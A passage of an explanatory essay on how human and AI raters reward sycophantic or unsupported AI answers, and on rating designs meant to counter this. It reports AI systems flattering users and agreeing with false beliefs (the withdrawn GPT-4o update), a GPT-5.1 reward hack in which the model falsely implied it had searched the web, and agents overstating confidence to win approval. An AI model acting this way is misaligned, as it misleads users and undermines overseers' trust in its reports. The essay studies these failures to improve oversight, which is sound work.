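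The human results support the same conclusion. Five crowdworkers without internet access compared each sycophantic answer with the fuller correction. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. The sycophantic answer flattered the user's belief, not the crowdworkers' own, unless they shared the misconception. When they chose it, they had probably found its argument more convincing.

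Sharma and colleagues also analysed 15,000 comparisons from the data that Anthropic had collected to train helpful models. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, and the researchers estimated how much each feature affected which answer people chose. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, and an authoritative tone was sometimes stronger. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

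One of the 23 features was being better supported, which meant using references and citations, and it came near the bottom of the published ranking. An answer can argue well for a claim without citing anything, so the result doesn't rule out a preference for answers that the evidence seems to favour. But in these data, agreement and confidence clearly mattered more than citations.

### Is the preference for agreement large?

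More recent evidence suggests the preference is weaker and less uniform. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. They had an AI judge grade how agreeable the answers in three human preference datasets were and label whether the user's claim was valid.

In the same Anthropic dataset, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected answer in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points for Chatbot Arena and 1.5 for Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had made a valid factual claim.

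There were exceptions. When users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Chatbot Arena's voters are the users themselves, so they may have been defending their own side of an argument. So the bias depends on who gives the ratings and what they are asked. A reward model might also learn to favour agreement from cases where the user is right, and then keep favouring it where the user is wrong.

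AI judges can also train models to agree when they shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. It agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than a model trained with instructions that played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. Randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

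### When training makes a small bias larger

Even a weak preference for agreement can affect how a model behaves after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, showed that light training makes a model agree with false beliefs more often if, among the answers it already gives, those that agree earn a higher average reward than those that correct.

The size of the shift also depends on how undecided the model was before training. Suppose agreeing answers score one point higher than corrections, and one extra point multiplies an answer's relative frequency by about 2.7. A model that agreed with a false belief 30% of the time would then do so 54% of the time, while one that agreed 1% of the time would rise to 2.7%. Models should therefore become most sycophantic on questions where they were already unsure, which raters often find hard too.

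Under heavier selection, the average reward no longer reliably predicts which kind of answer will be chosen. In an invented example, half of a model's answers correct the user and always score 1. The other half agree with the user and score 0, except that one in a hundred of them is so persuasive that it scores 3. Corrections score much higher on average, and choosing the best of four answers cuts the rate of agreement from 50% to 8%. But choosing the best of 64 raises it to 27%, and choosing the best of 1,000 raises it to 99%, because a set that large almost certainly includes one of the persuasive answers. A developer who tested only light selection would conclude that the reward model discourages sycophancy.

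Sharma's experiments fall between these outcomes. The researchers told a model to be sycophantic, then had the Claude 2 reward model choose the best of 4,096 answers on the hardest misconceptions. Selection reduced sycophancy, but about 75% of the chosen answers were still sycophantic. An ideal selector would have reduced this to about 25%, so for roughly half of these misconceptions the reward model chose a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was available.

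Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that this changed the models' behaviour in every set-up they tested.

### Two failures in deployed models

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of releasing it. The update had made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this behavior to several changes that had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. One of the changes was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

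The evaluation had a similar weakness because, as in Ziegler's early experiments, it relied on the same kind of judgment that had shaped the model. The users who tried the update in advance liked it, and OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before release. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

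The thumbs-up signal mainly rewarded agreement. Someone who clicks thumbs-up is saying that they liked the answer, not that it is probably true, so the case doesn't show that people mistake evidential support for probability. It also wasn't a controlled test of the signal, because OpenAI changed several things at once. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment.

A training bug later rewarded GPT-5.1 for superficial use of its web tool, according to an OpenAI passage quoted by a forum user, Jayjader. The model learned to use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI called this "calculator hacking" and found that it made up most of the model's deceptive behaviour at deployment. The website AI Productivity reports that models told users they had searched for the answer.

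Users have good reason to trust an answer more if they believe it came from a search, so the false impression made the answers look better supported than they were. But the reward came from a bug, so better rating instructions would not have prevented the problem. Nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that raters had preferred these answers.

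## Which changes to the rating task bring scores closer to the truth?

Developers might bring scores closer to the truth by changing what they pay raters for, what they ask them or what they show them, but the evidence for these changes is uneven. Researchers have tested opposing arguments and hidden rationales on both people and AI judges. They have tested warning judges and having them solve the problem first mainly on AI judges, and payment and discussion on students given the Linda problem. Nobody seems to have tested separate questions about support and probability, or ways of combining ratings of single claims, on raters of AI answers.

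### Paying for correct answers and letting raters talk

If people judge by support because it takes less effort than working out a probability, paying them for the correct answer should help. In *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) gave 361 students a version of the Linda problem with only two options, bank teller and feminist bank teller. Some students received $2 whatever they answered. Others were told that one answer was correct and would earn them $4. Students worked alone or talked quietly in groups of two or three before making their own choices. The table gives the share who chose the conjunction, feminist bank teller.

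| Payment | Alone | In pairs | In threes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 for any answer | 58% | 48% | 26% |
| $4 for the correct answer | 33% | 13% | 10% |

Payment and discussion both reduced errors, and together they removed most of them. Payment may not account for all of the difference between the rows, because only the paid students were told that there was a correct answer.

Discussion can also correct a mistake that most raters share, which a majority vote cannot. If three unpaid students had answered alone and then voted, the majority would have been wrong about 62% of the time, slightly more often than one student, because a vote reinforces whatever most people already think. After students talked in threes, only 26% were wrong. The conjunction rule is easy to explain, so one person who sees it can often convince the others. Developers who combine several raters' independent scores get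 the benefits of a vote but not those of a discussion.

Charness and colleagues' conclusion that the fallacy is "of no serious concern for economics" is too optimistic for rating AI answers. Their students compared two statements that differed by one detail and needed only logic to find the correct one. Raters often lack the knowledge to judge an answer, however hard they think. In both Palod's study of exam problems and Wen's study of trained models, people earned more for correct judgments but still accepted many wrong answers. Developers also have to check an answer themselves before they can pay raters for judging it correctly.

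The size of the effect also depends on the problem. Deleting the word "single" from Linda's description reduced errors about as much as the reward had. Among students working alone, the error rate fell to 36% without the reward and 28% with it.

### Asking for a probability and rewarding honesty

A single score cannot show whether a rater was reporting evidential support or probability of truth. Developers could ask raters to score separately how strongly the evidence favours the answer and how likely the answer is to be correct, from 0 to 100%, then train the reward model only on the second score. GopherCite's raters filled in separate fields for "plausible" and "supported", but neither field recorded how likely the answer was to be true.

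Separate fields for support and probability might not be enough. In the study by Tentori, Chater and Crupi that used a survey of students, participants judged the two separately, and their support judgments still predicted the errors in their probability judgments.

Developers could also pay raters according to how good their probabilities turn out to be. A common method is the Brier score, which is a penalty:

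penalty = (reported probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Suppose a rater thinks an answer has a 60% chance of being correct. The average penalties the rater should expect are:

- for reporting 60%: 0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24
- for reporting 80%: 0.6 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.28

If a rater believes a claim is 60% likely to be true, reporting any other number under a squared-error penalty raises the expected penalty by the square of the gap. A report that is 20 percentage points off adds 0.2², or 0.04. A scoring rule is "strictly proper" if people always expect to lose by misreporting what they believe, as *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) explains. Rewarding plain accuracy does not have this property, as *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*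 (2026) points out for predictive models. A rater who only has to be on the right side of 50% loses nothing by reporting 99% instead of 60%.

The method also works for forms with several fields. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (2025) gives the example of a peer grader who separately rates whether a statement is correct, whether its proof is correct and how clear it is. Under a proper rule, the grader gets the best expected score by reporting an honest estimate in every field.

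But these rules reward raters for reporting what they believe, even if they are mistaken. If a fitting detail has convinced a rater that an answer is 80% likely to be true, the honest report is 80%. Payment would help more if raters know the probability but report something else, or if their scores teach them over time that they are overconfident. The incentive against moderate exaggeration is also weak. A rater who earns £1 minus the penalty for each checked answer loses only 4p on average by reporting 80% instead of a correct 60%.

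A person or system may also report dishonestly when the report decides something they care about. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) analyse this problem in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, with oversight of AI agents as one application. Suppose an agent reports the chance that its own work is correct, and approval is worth 0.1 to it on the scale of the Brier penalty. If it believes 60% but needs to report 70% for approval, exaggerating adds 0.01 to its expected penalty but gains it 0.1. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the best approval rule always creates such a conflict when perfect screening is possible. They also show that a suitable cut-off can still approve the right agents, even though some exaggerate.

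For models that state their own confidence, *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) combines the Brier penalty with a reward for being correct and proves that the combination favours both correct answers and honest confidence. With the penalty alone, a model could avoid any loss by giving an answer sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Under the combined reward, overstating confidence lowers the model's score on average, whereas the reward models that Leng and Fein tested tended to score overconfident answers higher. The method works only where developers can check the answers.

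### Rating claims one at a time

A rater who scores a whole answer may let one well-supported detail raise the score. Rating each claim separately can prevent this, but only if the developer combines the ratings in a way that follows the conjunction rule, which says that a whole answer can't be more probable than any one of its claims.

In the hot-laptop example, the faulty chip had a 10% chance and the clogged fan 35%. Multiplying the two gives 3.5% for the full diagnosis, and taking the lower one gives 10%, so adding the fan cannot raise the score with either method. Averaging them gives 22.5%, which brings back the error of rating the full diagnosis as more likely than the faulty chip alone.

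Multiplying the claims' ratings is exact only if the claims are independent. If two claims make each other more likely, as claims about a single cause often do, the probability that both are true lies between the product and the lower rating. The choice between multiplying and using the lowest rating matters most for long answers. For twenty claims that are each 95% likely, the product is 36%, while the lowest rating is 95%.

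Both methods discourage useful detail, because an extra claim can lower the total but never raise it. A model trained on such totals would do best by saying as little as possible. Developers could therefore score usefulness separately, for example by adding one point for each relevant claim that is true and subtracting four for each that is false. A claim then raises the expected score only if it is more than 80% likely to be true. The claims must be relevant because a model could otherwise collect points for safe trivia, such as fingerprints on the screen.

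Splitting an answer into separate claims does not stop evidential support from distorting the rating of a single claim. A rater who judges only whether there is dust in the fan still knows that the laptop is hot and may overestimate the chance of dust.

The closest test with human raters is Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). Raters recruited online checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. An AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained whether each claim was accurate and gave a verdict. Different groups of raters saw different parts of this output.

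The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant was least sure of its verdict. Seeing the list of claims did not significantly improve raters' accuracy, but the list always came with the assistant's reasoning, and raters still gave one verdict for the whole sentence. So the experiment does not show what would happen if people rated each claim and a formula combined their ratings.

### Showing the case against an answer

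A rater who sees only an argument for an answer gets one side of the evidence, and a critic can supply the other. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether this helps AI judges. A stronger model attempted programming problems or visual puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. The puzzles came from ARC-AGI-2, which requires inferring a rule from examples of coloured grids.

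The judge saw the solution alone, the solution with its author's defence, or a debate between the author and a critic. The critic could agree with the author. The table shows wrong solutions that the judge accepted, then correct solutions that it rejected, each as a percentage of all solutions.

| Judge and task | Solution alone | With its author's defence | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 13.3 / 10.8 | 18.3 / 0.8 | 8.3 / 0.0 |
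| Claude Opus 4.5, puzzles | 16.0 / 21.0 | 27.7 / 2.5 | 18.5 / 0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, programs | 17.0 / 4.7 | 16.0 / 3.5 | 8.7 / 3.4 |
| gpt-oss-20B, programs | 13.0 / 3.7 | 13.5 / 4.6 | 13.5 / 3.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, programs | 11.3 / 13.8 | 13.3 / 10.3 | 14.9 / 7.5 |

When judges heard only the defence, they erred mostly by accepting wrong solutions. These acceptances made up between 75% and 96% of errors for four of the judges and 56% for Qwen3-4B. On the puzzles, judges accepted more wrong solutions with the defence than when they saw the solution alone, but they rejected almost no correct ones, so they made fewer errors overall. Whether the defence is worth showing therefore depends on which error does more harm. Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong answer is worse in training, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable.

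Compared with the defence alone, the debate reduced wrong acceptances by 7 to 10 percentage points for the first three judges in the table. Their macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, rose by 14 to 16 points out of 100. Qwen3.5-35B gained only 7 points with simpler instructions. The other two judges showed no clear improvement.

The critic helped when it spotted errors better than the judge did and the judge checked its claims. In one case, a program was supposed to build a tree whose branch sizes added up to a given total. Without the critic, the judge tried familiar examples and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out that some totals were impossible, the judge tried one and found the mistake.

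The gpt-oss judge tended to do less checking of its own after hearing a critic. An AI reviewer found independent checking in 82% of the judge's correct verdicts when the judge had heard only the defence, but in 31% after a debate. In one case, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when the input was zero, and the judge dismissed the warning by citing a special rule for zero that the program did not contain.

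A single critique at the start gave nearly all the benefit, and longer debates added little. Having two independent authors each defend their own solution was less effective than having a critic. Using a stronger judge for Qwen's programs reduced the gain from debate from 14 points to about 3, mainly because that judge made fewer errors without help. The study measured the accuracy of the verdicts but did not train a model on them.

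Results with people are less encouraging. In the earlier human studies, arguments on both sides sometimes made people more sceptical but did not clearly make them better judges. Jain and colleagues also showed some raters a full case for "accurate" and another for "inaccurate", and these raters were no more accurate than raters without help. They had at least twice as much text to read as the other groups, and the assistant had not been trained to argue both sides.

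The difference may also arise because every answer in the human studies came with an argument against it, so people could not use the existence of an objection to judge whether the answer was correct. A critic who is free to agree will usually object more often to wrong answers, so an objection is itself evidence that the answer is wrong.

### Warnings and solving the problem first

Adding a warning to a rating task takes almost no effort. Cai and colleagues studied judges that read images, and tested five one-sentence instructions on ten of them, which saw persuasive arguments for the answers. The table gives averages over the ten judges, with d′ calculated from those averages.

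| What the judge saw | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 77.5% | 59.8% | 0.51 |
| Argument, no extra instruction | 88.7% | 75.6% | 0.52 |
| "Be conservative in accepting" the answer | 85.7% | 69.6% | 0.55 |
| Work out your own answer first | 86.7% | 72.5% | 0.51 |
| The explanation may bias you | 88.3% | 74.7% | 0.53 |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 88.8% | 74.8% | 0.55 |
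| Summarise the explanation first | 88.2% | 75.8% | 0.49 |

On average, the two warnings about the explanation had almost no effect, and summarising it first had almost none either. The instruction to be conservative reversed a little over a third of the rise in wrong acceptances, and solving the problem first reversed about a fifth. Both changes mostly made judges a little stricter with every answer and did little to help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

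These averages combine very different results from individual models. The instruction to be conservative raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate from 26% to 49% for incorrect answers, but also from 10% to 25% for correct ones. It slightly lowered InternVL3.5-8B's rejection rate for incorrect answers. Gemini 3 Flash judged better when it solved the problem first, rejecting seven percentage points more of the incorrect answers and hardly any more of the correct ones. Solving first presumably helps only judges that can solve the problem, and the judges in this study often could not.

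Stronger warnings can make judgments less accurate. In Elasky and colleagues' programming experiments, the original instructions told judges to treat the author's defence of a program as biased and to test the program themselves. Removing these and two related instructions raised Qwen3.5-35B's macro-F1 by about 8 points when it was given only the author's side. The instructions seem to have led it to report nonexistent faults in correct programs. But gpt-oss-20B did worse without them, partly because it produced more verdicts in an unreadable format.

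There is less evidence about warnings for people. Jain and colleagues warned raters in several places that the assistant could be misleading, but raters still followed its wrong verdicts too often when they saw its verdicts and reasoning together. Because the study had no group that received no warning, we can't tell whether the warnings helped. The researchers also cite earlier work in which people relied less on AI advice when they had to make their own decision before seeing it.

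### Hiding the rationale

Hiding rationales from raters prevents them from giving the rationales too much credit, but also from learning from them. In the earlier example, where half of the answers were correct, a rater who used the rationales perfectly would report 60% after a convincing one and 20% otherwise. That rater's average Brier penalty would be 0.22, compared with 0.25 for a rater who sees no rationales and reports 50% every time.

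A rater who reports 80% after a convincing rationale and 20% otherwise has a penalty of exactly 0.25, and hiding the rationales would not change it. Hiding them would help raters who overreact more than this and hurt those who overreact less. Developers therefore need to know how informative the rationales are and how far raters overreact to them.

In Cai's study, hiding explanations from AI judges mainly made them stricter with every answer. On the visual puzzles in Elasky's study, hiding the author's defence raised the error rate from 19% to 24% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 30% to 37% for Claude Opus 4.5, because the defence had helped these models recognise correct solutions.

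Developers can also show raters the evidence without the assistant's argument. Of the versions that Jain and colleagues tried on the 280 difficult sentences, only search results with selected quotations significantly improved raters' accuracy, from about 69% without help to 73%. These raters did better than unaided raters when the assistant's verdict, which they didn't see, was right (79% against 71%), and no worse when it was wrong (64% against 62%). Raters who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

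This gain came from sentences on which the assistant was right only about 60% of the time, so its reasoning was unusually likely to mislead. Over the full set, the assistant was 88% accurate, which was better than the raters. Overall accuracy was highest, at 91%, when the researchers accepted the assistant's verdict if it was confident and otherwise took a majority vote of raters who had seen the quotations. However, they chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences, and many of the raters had already practised the task.

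Hiding an explanation may also lead people to read more of the evidence, as it seems to have done in the fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues. Participants who saw explanations still turned to the evidence when an explanation seemed insufficient or flawed, but a polished explanation of a wrong answer may not prompt people to do so. Developers could show the sources first and reveal the explanation after the rater gives a provisional score. Comparing that score with the final one would also show how much the explanation changed the rating.

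The best way to set up the task can change as raters gain experience. In a later round of Jain's experiments, raters from the same pool were about 83% accurate without help, up from 75% in the first round. Showing them the quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing the assistant's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made it worse.
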